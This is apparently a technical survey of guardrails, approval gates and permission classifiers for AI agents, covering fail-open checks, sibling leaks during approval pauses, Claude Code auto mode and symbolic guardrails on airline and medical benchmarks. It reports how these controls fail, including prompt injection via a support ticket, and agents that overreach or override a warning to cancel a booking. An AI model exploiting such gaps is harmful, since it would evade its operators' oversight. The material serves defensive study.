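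ACS keeps no memory between checks, so a policy can take account of earlier events only if the host includes them in the snapshot. In Microsoft's example, a credential for the messaging service Slack is harmless for posting a meeting summary but dangerous once the agent has read a confidential document. A policy can catch the second case if the host has recorded the document and its label. If the host omits them, a policy that checks for confidential labels finds none and allows the post. The fail-closed rule doesn't apply, because the check worked correctly on incomplete information. A policy that requires a complete record before allowing anything would be safer.

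Annotations add another weakness. The policy engine is symbolic, but it may use evidence from a classifier or a language model, and its decision is then no more reliable than that evidence.

Finally, the agent must not be able to alter the host. *Microsoft Agent Governance Toolkit*, a third-party summary, says the toolkit enforces its rules in Python code around the agent, not in the operating system, and that its documentation recommends separate containers for isolation. Without isolation, an agent that can run commands may be able to edit the manifest or call the mail server directly. ACS mainly helps with verification, one of Anderson's three requirements, because it puts the rules in one readable place. The other two, running on every action and resisting tampering, depend on how a company builds the host.

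A host can fail to enforce its own verdicts. Weng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Code Becomes an LLM Call*, tested Skyvern, an agent that operates web browsers. Its policy engine denied a dangerous click in every run, but the code that carries out clicks never read the decision.

### Fail-open checks in 40 agent systems

Skyvern was one of 40 popular open-source agents in that study, which appeared in October 2026. Weng and colleagues examined 496 call sites, which are places where a program sends a request to a model and acts on the reply. They wanted to know whether each program makes the checks it needs. Reading the code cannot settle that, because nothing in the code shows that a check is missing.

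They therefore divided the comparison among four AI agents. The first described what each call site was supposed to achieve, and the second derived the necessary conditions from that description without seeing the code. The third listed the conditions the code actually imposed, and the fourth compared the two lists. Human reviewers made 17,428 judgements during the process to validate the work.

At 82% of the call sites, code ran checks both before and after the model call. But only 5.3% met every condition the comparison required, and 63% of the 2,699 conditions were unmet. The code typically checked the form of a reply but not its meaning, such as whether the model had chosen a tool it had been offered.

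In 130 cases the code permitted behaviour that the condition ruled out, which is worse than omitting a check. Weng and colleagues call these conflicting verdicts and attribute 57 of them, or 44%, to fail-open handling. For example, STORM, a program that writes encyclopedia-style articles, uses a model to judge whether a topic is appropriate and rejects the topic only if the reply begins with "No". The topic is therefore approved if the model replies "no" in lower case or refuses to answer.

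Gemini CLI users can switch on a policy enforcer that asks a model whether a proposed tool call complies with a security policy. The model must answer allow, deny or ask the user. The code returns "allow" if the reply is empty, if it cannot parse the reply or if the request fails, and it judges a tool without a policy against an empty one. Five of the function's six return paths allow the call. Two later guards would refuse the call if a checker raised an error, but the enforcer has already turned the error into an ordinary approval, so these guards do not catch it.

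Weng and colleagues then looked for gaps that could cause harm. They grouped the dangerous ones into 60 mechanisms and triggered 38 of them, 36 with a real model. Small code changes stopped the original exploit in all 38 cases but closed the gap completely in only 23. Closing some of the rest required judging meaning, which can't be done by matching fixed patterns.

The list of necessary conditions is a judgement, and other analysts might have drawn up a somewhat different one. The study examined only finished agents, not frameworks such as OpenAI's SDK, so it does not show how much the frameworks' defaults contribute to what developers build. For frameworks, Weng and colleagues recommend that parsers raise an error when they fail and that the code running tools reject any call outside the declared set.

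### The case for parallel and fail-open defaults

The most obvious argument for OpenAI's choices is speed. A guardrail that calls another model delays every customer, though nearly all of them have done nothing wrong. OpenAI's *Examples* labels streaming an answer while the guardrails run as "fast" and fully validating it first as "slow". If the agent's tools can only read data, such as order records, the worst result of a late guardrail may be an unnecessary lookup.

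The other argument is availability. Suppose a shop runs five guardrails, each of which depends on a service that works 99.9% of the time, and their failures are independent. If all five have to succeed, only $0.999^5$, or about 99.5%, of requests get through. The shop then turns away about one customer in 200 because of faults in its own checks, which is hard to justify for a filter against homework questions.

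The study by Weng and colleagues gives some support to failing open. They found 146 cases of fail-open handling, but only one in which the missing check would have even narrowed an attack they judged feasible. Failing to check the model's chosen action was much more dangerous, since enforcing the missing check would have broken or narrowed the attack in 23 of 138 cases. A developer with limited time should probably fix that first.

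This evidence leaves out the most important cases, though. The study traced harmful replies from models and excluded faults that only appear under a non-default setting, which would rule out an optional feature like Gemini CLI's enforcer. It also didn't test what happens when an attacker deliberately breaks the check, perhaps by sending a message so long that the classifier times out. The 99.9% figure is irrelevant against such an attacker, who can choose when the check fails.

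The harm from a failed check depends on what the check protects, and Arcjet's defaults reflect this. Its check on incoming text lets the run start if the check can't be evaluated, while its tool wrappers refuse the call. OpenAI similarly advises developers of cybersecurity agents to evaluate each sensitive tool call before it runs and to refuse the call if the review times out. The lamp shop could do the same by running its homework filter in parallel and letting it fail open, while its refund check blocks and fails closed. This takes some extra work in the OpenAI Guardrails package, because developers choose the error setting for a whole client and not for each guardrail.

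## Approval and stop buttons in six agent frameworks

A guardrail decides automatically, but some actions need a person's decision. OpenAI promises developers who use its Agents SDK that when a tool call needs approval, "the run pauses until you approve or reject it". A manager at the lamp shop would take this to mean that nothing happens until someone clicks. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) tested this expectation in six widely used frameworks, along with people's expectations of cancel buttons and time limits. None of the six met every expectation.

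### Four promises

Khan sets out four promises that an operator reads into these controls:

- Nothing under the operator's control takes effect between the pause and the decision.
- A rejected action never happens.
- Resuming a run repeats nothing it has already done.
- Once the framework reports that a run was cancelled or timed out, nothing more from that run takes effect.

An action takes effect when the tool can no longer take it back, for example when the mail server accepts an e-mail. No framework's developers wrote a specification for these promises, so Khan infers them from the controls' names and documentation. Khan therefore calls a failure a mismatch with expectations and leaves the maintainers to decide whether it is a bug.

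### Testing the controls without a model

Khan left the language model out of the tests because the framework handles pausing and cancelling, and this also removed a source of random variation. Each test is a small workflow of ordinary functions with one control in it. Where a real agent would send an email or a payment, the function adds a line to a log, which shows when and how many times each action happened. Khan defined a violation before running each test, so the result is always yes or no. In the approval test, one branch of the workflow asks for approval while a parallel branch writes to the log, and any line that appears during the pause is a violation. Every result was the same in at least three separate computing environments.

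| Framework | Pause and rejection | Resume | Cancel | Timeout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph (Python) | Fails | Fails | Fails for tools on worker threads | Fails |
| LangGraph.js (JavaScript) | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| LlamaIndex Workflows | Fails | Holds | Fails for tools on worker threads | Holds |
| Microsoft Agent Framework | Fails | Holds | Fails for tools on worker threads | Fails |
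| OpenAI Agents SDK | Fails | Holds | Fails for tools on worker threads | Holds |
| CrewAI | Has no approval before the action | Not tested | Fails | Caller waits past the deadline and the action still happens |

The resume failure comes from LangGraph's design, which reruns the interrupted step from the beginning after a pause. A step that charges a card and then asks for approval therefore charges the card twice. LangGraph's documentation mentions this repetition, and three other frameworks avoid it by saving completed work. Cancellation fails in Python because there is no safe way to kill a running thread, which is also why tools could keep running after a guardrail raised an error.

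The frameworks also differ on timeouts. OpenAI's SDK does not allow its timeout on a tool that it could not interrupt, which is a simple way to avoid offering a timeout that would not work. LangGraph's Python version and Microsoft's framework have no built-in timeout for a whole run, so Khan tested them with a deadline set by the calling program. These differences show that developers can avoid several of the faults. However, the pause failed in all five frameworks that offer approval before an action.

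### An e-mail that leaves during the pause

Suppose the shop's agent makes two calls in one turn. One refunds $180 and needs the manager's approval. The other sends the customer an e-mail saying the money is on its way, and needs no approval because most of the shop's e-mails are harmless.

1. The framework starts both calls as parallel branches of the same step.
2. The refund branch reaches its approval request and stops.
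3. The e-mail branch carries on, and the mail server accepts the message.
4. The step ends. Only now does the framework hand control back to the shop's program, which shows the manager the request.
5. The manager rejects the refund. The shop keeps its money, but the customer has a written promise of $180.

Khan calls this a sibling leak. The manager could not prevent it by responding faster, because the e-mail is sent before the request appears on the screen. Khan generated 1,000 random LangGraph workflows, and the leak affected only actions that shared a step with the approval request. All 577 of these happened during the pause, and none of the 694 actions scheduled for later steps did.

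The refund waits in this example because OpenAI's SDK records an interruption instead of running a tool marked for approval. Other tools that run alongside it may still do harm, for example by sending an e-mail or making a second payment. An order lookup is harmless, and the shop would probably want it to continue.

### How often models trigger the leak

The leak can occur only when a model requests several actions in one turn. Khan wrote ten tasks that might cause this and ran each 100 times per model, counting the turns that combined a consequential call with a harmless lookup. Khan then ran live models in an unmodified copy of LangGraph on the three tasks most likely to trigger the leak.

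| Model | Combined calls, ten tasks | Leaks in live runs, three tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14% | 133 of 300 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 8% | 56 of 300 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4% | 26 of 300 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 2% | Not run |
| DeepSeek | 0% | 0 of 300 |

The 1,200 live runs produced 215 leaks in total. Whenever a model combined the calls, the consequential action happened during the pause, largely because Khan's test put the approval request on one branch and the consequential action on another. If the refund tool had its own approval requirement, the refund would wait for approval and only the lookup would run. The live runs confirm how the leak works, but their leak rate is a poor estimate of how often a real shop would suffer harm.

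Two consequential actions in one turn are more worrying, but they were uncommon on τ-bench. Khan recorded 431 turns in which GPT-4o or Claude called tools. Of these, 71 included a consequential call, and none of those 71 also included a lookup. GPT-4o made two or more consequential calls in 9 of its 52 such turns, and Claude never did. Both models mostly gathered information in parallel and then acted one step at a time.

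The models only tend to do this, and it depends on the task. Khan gave GPT-4o five jobs that each require two consequential actions, such as deploying software and notifying people, and it requested both at once in all 500 runs. Of τ-bench's 115 shop tasks, 45 need at least two such actions. An attacker can also trigger combined requests. When Khan planted an instruction in a support ticket, GPT-4o requested a refund alongside lookups in 95 of 100 runs, Llama 3.3 in 19, Claude in 7 and Gemini in none. GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 are old models, and nobody has published the same measurement for the newest ones.

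Khan also collected 13 public incident reports from the issue trackers of LangGraph, LangGraph.js and LlamaIndex. Six concern repeated actions, two concern runs that kept going after cancellation, and five concern approval requests that arrive in parallel. None of these five describes the main fault, in which an action goes ahead while somebody is still deciding whether to approve it. Khan suggests that operators may never notice this fault or may blame the tool. That is plausible, but the fault still has no confirmed case outside of tests.

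### How SoundGate holds, rejects, deduplicates and fences

Khan's repair is SoundGate, a small program that runs separately from the framework. The developer wraps each consequential tool in about 20 lines of code, which submit the action to SoundGate and carry it out only if the answer is "release". A submission contains the run's identifier, a key that names the action (say, "refund" and the order number) and a flag for whether it needs approval. SoundGate then goes through these checks in order:

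1. If someone has cancelled the run, it refuses. A leftover thread may go on computing, but its action never happens. Khan calls this the fence.
2. If it has already released this action in this run, it refuses the repeat as a duplicate.
3. If someone has rejected the action, it refuses, however often the agent submits it again.
4. If the action needs approval, it holds the action until a decision arrives.
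5. Otherwise it releases the action and records the release.

None of the 1,200 live runs leaked with SoundGate in place. However, SoundGate does not freeze the whole run, so in the lamp example it would hold the e-mail only if the shop had marked e-mails as needing approval. A shop on OpenAI's SDK could probably get the same result by marking the e-mail tool. SoundGate is more useful to a company that uses several frameworks, because the same gate works under all six and also stops repeated and late actions.

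If the wrapper generates a new key for every attempt, SoundGate cannot detect a repeat. If two genuine refunds share a key, SoundGate refuses the second, but someone will notice that error. Each approval must carry a cryptographic signature, so an agent without the secret cannot approve its own refund. When SoundGate is unreachable, the wrapper refuses the action. A held action can wait indefinitely unless the shop adds a timer to reject it.

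Khan verified a mathematical model of SoundGate's decision rules with several tools. One proved that the rules hold for any number of runs and actions. Another searched all of the roughly 75 million states of a smaller version with simultaneous requests and found no violation. To connect the model to the real code, Khan ran the same 12 million random operations through both and got identical results each time. Khan acknowledges that this last step is testing, not proof. The work uncovered two bugs that earlier tests had missed, one of which could release the same action twice.

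The gate added a median of 1.1 milliseconds per write in 20 τ-bench shop conversations, which took 30 to 40 seconds each, and it released all 20 legitimate writes. Saving every decision to disk first, so that a crash cannot erase it, raises the delay to roughly 10 milliseconds.

The proofs assume complete mediation, which SoundGate alone cannot guarantee. If a developer forgets to wrap a tool, its calls bypass the gate. Khan considers finding every such tool in a real codebase the main effort in adopting SoundGate. Operating-system rules that let tools connect only to SoundGate can turn a forgotten wrapper into a visible error, at least for actions that use the network.

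An approval can also become outdated, and none of the four promises covers this. *When the Approved File Is Unchanged* (2026) demonstrates the problem with a deployment file that runs a script, which reads permissions from a third file. The researchers edited the permissions file after the approval. A gate that rechecked only the approved file let the command run, and the deployment included administrator rights, but a gate that had recorded all three files at approval blocked the command.

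### Approving without looking

An approval gate that works correctly still only carries out the decision it receives. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users of the coding agent accepted 93% of permission prompts. By August the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A high rate alone doesn't show that users approve carelessly, since most requests are probably harmless. Users rejected 39% of the plans Claude showed them for approval, so they don't accept every kind of request as readily.

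To measure attention directly, Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a prompt for a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Developers may be more careful with their own projects, since the testers worked in a test environment and had little to lose. Low stakes are a less likely explanation for the decline over a session, because the testers had just as little to lose at the start. Anthropic published the result while arguing for its automated alternative to permission prompts.

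*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) reports an independent experiment in which 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages. People who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of those that overreached.

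In a second group, a model allowed eight routine actions and passed the other ten to the person, including all seven that overstepped. People in this group blocked 53.9% of the overstepping actions. A third group wrote standing rules beforehand and blocked only about 40%, mostly because they chose "ask me" and then approved the actions when asked.

Some of these approvals may have been sincere. Most participants let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which nobody had requested but many people would welcome. The 40% to 60% of overreach that participants allowed therefore partly reflects actions they didn't mind.

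Approval prompts often give users too little information to judge an action. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents causing trouble with files and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had approved everything automatically. In 31, the prompt was too uninformative, as when it showed only `python3 setup.py` and not what the script does. Practitioners interviewed and surveyed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described giving up on reviewing because of time pressure, fatigue or too much information.

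### Claude Code's auto mode

Anthropic introduced auto mode on 24 March 2026 (*Auto mode for Claude Code*, 2026). In this mode, a classifier checks actions before they run and makes many of the decisions that users used to make. Reading files and editing files inside the project need no check. For shell commands, web requests and most other actions, a quick first pass gives only a yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it flags the action, a second pass reasons about the same material before deciding.

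The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its tools. The agent's explanations therefore can't influence the classifier's decisions, and an instruction hidden in a web page doesn't reach it directly. When the classifier blocks an action, Claude receives the reason and looks for a safer alternative. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the program goes back to asking a human for approval. If no human is available, it stops.

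Anthropic published error rates for the March version:

| Test set | Error measured | First pass alone | Both passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic staff | Harmless actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real actions that overstepped the user's request | Dangerous actions allowed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | Dangerous actions allowed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

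The second pass removes nearly all the false alarms but lets through more dangerous actions. The 17% is based on only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but accepted weak evidence of consent. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up the PR" (tidy a set of code changes) hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

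In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave auto mode deliberately ambiguous requests. Of the 253 actions that changed something, 93 were file edits, which skip the classifier. Anthropic says it exempts them because users can review edits inside a project through version control, but that helps only after a bad edit has been made, and only if someone reviews it.

Other harm can't be detected by reading the command alone. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of `make clean && make`, which deletes temporary files in one project and the source code in another, depending on a file that the command reads. The paper's alternative, Caper, runs the command in a sandbox, shows a model what changed, and undoes the changes if the model rejects them. On tasks with harm hidden inside a tool, 7.8% of Caper's runs ended in harm, compared with at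 least 35.3% for each of six existing systems, one of which was auto mode with a substitute classifier model.

Anthropic has since strengthened auto mode. In the study with paid testers, it blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, while the testers blocked 13.6%. In an evaluation that Anthropic commissioned, none of 720 prompt-injection attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. Willison (2026) would like more independent confirmation of that result. It is also weak evidence about the classifier, because attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average even with all permission checks switched off.

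Auto mode became the default on several subscription plans in August, and the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) lists it as the built-in starting mode on every plan from version 2.1.283. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

### Late decisions and careless ones

SoundGate solves the problem of decisions that come too late or don't last. If the manager rejects the refund, it stays rejected, but SoundGate also reliably releases a refund that the manager approves without reading. Auto mode addresses careless approvals by asking people less often and catching commands they would have approved without checking. It doesn't fix pauses and cancellations in other frameworks. Like the model-based refund check, it only supports the rule the user had in mind.

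A company can combine the two approaches. SoundGate accepts a decision from anyone who holds the signing secret, so the lamp shop could let a classifier settle routine e-mails and leave refunds above $50 to the manager. The manager would then see far fewer requests, but might not review them more carefully. In Yan's experiment, people who approved every action saw 18 prompts and accepted 40% of the overreach they were shown. When a model screened the actions first, people saw ten prompts and accepted 46% of the overreach they were shown.

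## Moving rules from the prompt into the tools of airline, car and medical agents

Some decisions that approval prompts leave to a person need no judgement. An airline's database records whether a plane has taken off, so a few lines of code can determine whether a customer may still cancel a ticket for that flight. Hong and colleagues, at Carnegie Mellon University, call such a check a symbolic guardrail. They studied how many safety rules developers can write this way, and how well agents work with those checks in place.

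Their claims are about domain-specific agents, which do a fixed range of work with tools made for it. An airline's agent can look up and cancel bookings but cannot browse the web or run programs. A general-purpose agent such as Claude Code takes on open-ended tasks, and its shell and internet access let it do much of what a person could do at the same computer.

### How many benchmarks state their rules

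Hong and colleagues searched a preprint server for papers from January 2022 to March 2026 that test the safety or security of agents. After they removed robotics papers, 413 remained. GPT-5-nano then used titles and abstracts to discard 112 that did not propose a benchmark. On a sample of 100 papers, it had agreed closely with a human annotator. The researchers inspected the remaining 301 papers themselves and kept 80. Most of the 221 they rejected did not test agents that call tools.

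Of the 80 benchmarks, 49 give the agent no safety rules. AgentHarm, for example, tests whether an agent refuses to forge a passport but gives it no rule that safety comes before the user's request. Another 19 set goals with undefined terms, such as declining to reveal "private" information. Only five state verifiable general rules, and two state verifiable rules for individual tasks. The remaining five are unclear.

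The researchers planned to reconstruct the missing rules for 20 of these benchmarks from the answers each one marks as correct, but gave up because the answers conflicted. In CRMArena-Pro, a test for sales software, the agent must refuse to say whether a sales lead qualifies when the user writes "considering recent discussions" but must answer when the user writes "after assessing recent discussions", and no rule fits both cases.

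Of the 80 benchmarks, 25 test domain-specific agents, and these include all five benchmarks with verifiable general rules. Hong and colleagues infer that listing the rules in advance is feasible when an agent has few tools. That is plausible, but five benchmarks is a tiny sample, and four of them simulate customer service. Benchmarks also reflect what researchers chose to test, and an airline's own staff manual may contain plenty of precise rules.

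### Six kinds of symbolic guardrail

Hong and colleagues next checked whether code could enforce each rule in three policies. These were the airline policy from τ²-bench, the policy from CAR-bench, which tests a voice assistant in a car, and a policy for MedAgentBench, which tests an assistant for electronic medical records. MedAgentBench has no safety policy of its own, so they had language models write one, partly from a description of the assistant and partly through an automated hazard analysis. The researchers excluded sentences that only give information or that the agent's behaviour cannot satisfy.

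| Policy | Candidate rules | Real requirements on the agent | Enforceable by code | Share of these that API validation covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench (airline) | 120 | 51 | 42 | 81% |
| CAR-bench | 18 | 18 | 17 | 65% |
| MedAgentBench | 88 | 57 | 34 | 47% |

The overall figure of 74% therefore averages over quite different policies, and the medical one, where code does worst, is also the one that no practitioner wrote. Hong and colleagues call a rule enforceable if at least one of six types of guardrail could enforce it:

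| Type | What the code does | Example for an airline agent |
|---|---|---|
| API validation | Tests a call's arguments against stored data before the tool runs | Cancel a ticket only if it belongs to the customer who is asking |
| Schema constraint | Rejects output that has the wrong form | Accept only a well-formed tool call or a message to the customer |
| Temporal logic | Restricts the order of calls | Block every other tool until the customer has logged in |
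| Information flow | Controls which data can reach which place | Keep other passengers' details away from the agent |
| User confirmation | Asks the customer directly, without relying on the model to ask | Require a confirmation before any cancellation |
| Response template | Shows fixed text in place of the model's wording | Display a standard summary after a cancellation |

API validation covers about two thirds of the enforceable rules. Most of these business rules govern when a record may change, depending on facts such as its owner, its status or an amount. The tool can check those facts first because they are in the database it is about to write to. Adding the other simple types (schema constraints, confirmations and templates) raises coverage to 95%. Only five rules, all medical, need temporal logic or information-flow control, which take more work to build.

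Some of these simple checks are weak because the model supplies the values being checked. The researchers had to add arguments to 6 of the 16 airline tools and 6 of the 8 medical ones. The original cancellation tool takes only a ticket number, while the guarded version also requires a customer ID and compares it with the ticket's owner. A model can pass this check for anyone by copying the owner's ID from the ticket, much as it could fill in its own "approved" field. The check would be stronger if the scaffold took the ID from the customer's login.

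### The flown-flight rule as code

The airline policy that Barres and colleagues published with τ²-bench forbids the agent to cancel a booking if the customer has already flown any part of it. The agent must transfer such a customer to a human. The policy also warns that the cancellation tool does not check the rules, so whether they hold depends on the model. A guardrail for this rule could look like this:

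```
function cancel_reservation(reservation_id):
    reservation = database.get_reservation(reservation_id)
    for flight in reservation.flights:
        status = database.get_status(flight.number, flight.date)
        if status not in ["available", "on time", "delayed", "cancelled"]:
            return error("Part of this trip may have been flown. "
                         "Transfer the customer to a human agent.")
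    # the other cancellation rules go here
    return database.cancel(reservation)
```

In the benchmark, the current time is 3 p.m. on 15 May 2024. Suppose a customer flew out on 12 May, has a return flight on 20 May, and asks the agent to cancel the whole booking because their plans have changed.

1. The model overlooks the rule and calls `cancel_reservation` with the booking's number.
2. The code fetches the booking and finds two flights.
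3. It looks up the flight of 12 May and gets the status "landed", which is not on the list.
4. It returns the error. The line that cancels the booking never runs.
5. The model reads the error and transfers the customer.

The code lists the statuses that permit a cancellation, so it refuses if the status is missing or unfamiliar. Listing the statuses that forbid one would be risky, because the only status the policy describes for a plane that has left is "flying", and it describes none for a plane that has landed. A programmer who blocked only "flying" would let customers cancel trips they had completed. Comparing the scheduled departure with the clock would cause other errors, since a delayed plane may still be at the gate.

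The comment in the code stands for one more requirement, that at least one of four conditions holds: the customer booked within the last 24 hours, the airline cancelled the flight, the ticket is for business class, or the customer's insurance covers the reason for cancelling. Code can check the first three against the database. For the fourth, it can confirm that the customer bought insurance, but there is only the customer's word for the illness or bad weather.

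In *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?*, Zhang, Kweon and Han (2026) found that the reference solutions for two tasks in an older version of the benchmark break even this precise rule by cancelling partly flown trips. An agent with a correct guardrail would fail both tasks. Princeton HAL's *Benchmark* page for the original τ-bench lists only 26 of the 50 airline tasks as kept, partly because some answer keys contradicted the policy. Hong and colleagues used a corrected set of 50 tasks for their experiment.

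### Rules that code could not decide

Hong and colleagues found no guardrail for 33 of the 126 requirements. Some of these govern tone, such as a medical assistant's duty to stay neutral. Others forbid the agent from making things up, and a program cannot tell an invented sentence from a supported one. Still others set the order of a conversation, such as asking for the customer's details before those of the trip. Temporal logic can enforce the order of tool calls, but not of these questions, because the agent asks them in ordinary text.

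Applying the remaining group of rules takes common sense. The airline's agent must not offer compensation unless the customer explicitly asks for it, and somebody has to decide whether "this delay ruined my weekend" is a request. A developer can replace the rule with one that code can check. Hong and colleagues suggest blocking the compensation tool until the customer's reply is exactly the word "compensation". But then asking for "some money back" would not unlock the tool. The airline would have to decide whether it prefers that error to occasionally giving a voucher to a customer who didn't ask for one.

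A model-based check can still cover the rules in these groups. The researchers regard their count as a lower bound, because a better programmer might find a way to enforce some of the 33.

### Violations and task success with guardrails

The experiment compared agents that had the rules only in their prompt with agents that had the same prompt and guarded tools. Another language model played the user. To count violations by the unguarded agents, the researchers ran the guardrails in the background, recording forbidden calls without stopping them. The MedAgentBench figures in this table compare the same eight tools with and without guardrails.

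| Test | Runs that broke an enforceable rule, prompt only | Success, prompt only | Success, guarded tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline, GPT-4o (50 tasks) | 52% | 36% | 48% |
| Airline, GPT-5 (50 tasks) | 20%, and 10% unclear | 68% | 70% |
| Car, GPT-5 (100 tasks) | 21% | 59% | 72% |
| Medical, GPT-5 (300 tasks) | 23% | 59% | 67% |
| Medical, manipulative users, GPT-5 (50 tasks) | 62%, and 4% unclear | Not measured | Not measured |

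The unclear runs come from the tools with added arguments. To find out what the unguarded agent would have entered for those arguments, the researchers rewound the run and asked the model to repeat its call with them included, but this sometimes failed. The improvement from GPT-4o to GPT-5 on the airline tasks could therefore be as small as a drop from 52% to 30%.

With guardrails, the violation rate was zero in every test because the same code defines a violation and blocks it. A guardrail that encodes its rule wrongly would therefore also score zero. CAR-bench's policy score, a partly independent measure that relies in part on a language model's judgement, rose from 0.83 to 0.97.

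The researchers' more surprising claim is that guardrails do not reduce task success, and the experiment gives no sign that they do. The gains in the car and medical tests are statistically significant. The gains in the airline tests are not and could be due to chance, though with 50 tasks only a large effect would have reached significance.

### Why a refusal can raise the score

Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026) report more airline runs in *Reason Less, Verify More*. They ran each of the 50 tasks five times with GPT-4o mini, with and without four small gates. The gates check whether a booking may be cancelled, check baggage changes, block changes to the number of passengers, and stop the agent from changing a record it has not read. With the gates, success rose from 29.6% to 42.0%, and a repetition with 15 new runs per task gave almost the same gain. The share of tasks solved in all five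 attempts rose from 8% to 26%.

The gates help because the airline's tools carry out forbidden changes without returning an error. In 78% of GPT-4o mini's failures, the database ended up wrong although no tool had reported an error, so the agent had no reason to reconsider. A gate turns the mistake into an error message that the agent can act on. In one task, the customer lies about the booking date. Agents with gates solved it in all 16 attempts, while agents without them solved it at most once in 16.

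Part of the gain also comes from how τ²-bench awards points. Zhang and colleagues count 24 tasks in which the right outcome is to change nothing, so blocking a forbidden cancellation leaves the database in the correct state. A real airline would also want to know whether the customer got useful help afterwards. In another task, the agent kept repeating its blocked request and failed all five attempts.

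Not all four gates contributed to the gain. Reddy and colleagues compared each blocked call with the reference solution. The cancellation gate was right all 161 times, but 40 of the baggage gate's 42 refusals blocked a change that the reference solution makes. They conclude that the cancellation gate accounts for almost all of the gain. Their removal test supports this only weakly, because removing that gate from a set of five lowered success by just 2 points, while removing any of the others raised it.

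The gates in the study by Reddy and colleagues fail open, which limits what it proves and is a poor choice for an action that the airline cannot easily undo. The study also limits its conclusions by not testing whether a more forceful prompt would have achieved the same result.

Zhang and colleagues come closer to that comparison. They gave the airline's rules to an open model, Qwen3-235B, in four ways and ran each version 100 times. All four versions included the full policy in the prompt.

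| What happens around a tool call | Success | Forbidden changes carried out |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 39% | 26 |
| The agent sees which rules apply to the record | 52% | 4 |
| The agent gets a warning but can repeat the call to override it | 49% | 8 |
| A gate refuses the call | 54% | 0 |

The last three success rates are too close to rank. Well-placed information helped customers about as much as a gate did, but only the gate reduced violations to zero. In one run, the agent read the warning and cancelled anyway as a "goodwill gesture" because the customer claimed a colleague had promised it.

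A gate raises an agent's success rate only if the model often attempts actions the gate forbids. Without a gate, Qwen3-235B broke a checkable rule in 24% of its runs. Qwen3.6-35B did so in only 3.5%, and the gate made no measurable difference to its success rate. GPT-5.2's success rate still rose from 61.2% to 71.6% in the study by Reddy and colleagues, but they did not repeat that test, and the true gain could be close to zero. Gates will probably have less to correct in newer models. A gate is still useful to an airline that cannot tolerate even rare violations, but the airline should not expect it to increase the number of solved cases.

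Gates also add little where the tools already refuse forbidden calls, as the shop's tools in τ²-bench often do. Reddy and colleagues saw a drop there from 62.5% to 57.8%, largely because of a bug in a gate. *NOMOS* (2026), which generates its gates from the written policy, improved results for the airline but not significantly for the shop. A gate that has to interpret free text can make results worse. On a test of remembering errands, Qwen3.6-35B scored lower with one of Zhang and colleagues' gates than it did unaided.

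Many failures involve no broken rule. In *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026), agents ran 2,640 trials of business tasks with explicit prohibitions. They obeyed every prohibition in 91.2% of the trials but completed only 66.8% correctly, so about three quarters of the failures were ordinary mistakes, such as a missing step. On the airline tasks, an eligibility rule likewise won't stop an agent from booking the wrong flight for an eligible customer.

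### From airline tools to a shell

No short list of tools covers everything an agent with a shell can do. MedAgentBench shows a mild version of this problem. In its original form, the agent has two general tools, one for reading from the records system and one for writing to it, and it composes each request itself. Without guardrails, GPT-5 broke an enforceable rule in 39% of runs with these tools, compared with 23% when it had eight specific tools. These figures are not exactly comparable, because more runs were unclear with the general tools. Hong and colleagues wrote their guardrails only for the eight specific tools, so they had already narrowed the agent's options before adding any checks.

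Coding agents do have precise rules. In *Correct Code, Broken Contributions?*, Dang, Goh and colleagues (2026) extracted 1,759 rules from the documentation of 12 open-source projects and turned 823 of them into code. For 64% of those 823, the code only approximates the rule. *ContextCov* (2026) similarly converts agents' instruction files into checks, but it turns rules about a program's architecture into guidance for a reviewer instead of code.

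In tests by Dang and colleagues, agents broke 43.1% of the rules that applied to them. When the researchers put the rules in a file and told the agents to read it, compliance rose by about 9 percentage points. Most of the rules concern things like documentation and test style, so the results are weak evidence of how agents handle dangerous actions. The checks ran after the agents had finished, so they could measure compliance but not enforce it.

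A developer can use a hook to block an action before it happens. *YUL* (2026) describes hooks as the user's own commands, which the scaffold runs at fixed points, such as before each tool call. A hook can limit the length of a commit message, the note that accompanies a code change, if the message is part of the command. If the command only starts a script, the hook gets as little information about the action as a user gets from an uninformative approval prompt. By contrast, the arguments of an airline's cancellation tool describe the whole action.

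Dhuri (2026), in *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, tested a filter on three coding agents that had shell access and whose own permission prompts were turned off. The agents worked on tasks designed to elicit forbidden requests to a simulated service, such as a destructive shortcut. The filter sat in front of the service and blocked these requests without using a model. The agents attempted forbidden requests in 5 of 90 steps, and the filter blocked all 11 requests. In 45 runs without the filter, forbidden requests reached the service seven times.

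Dhuri also gave some agents a page of rules, but an error in the script that ran the tests made it impossible to tell whether the page reduced the attempts. Two of the rules conflicted on these tasks, and the page lowered Codex CLI's score on hidden tests from 99.0% to 67.7%.

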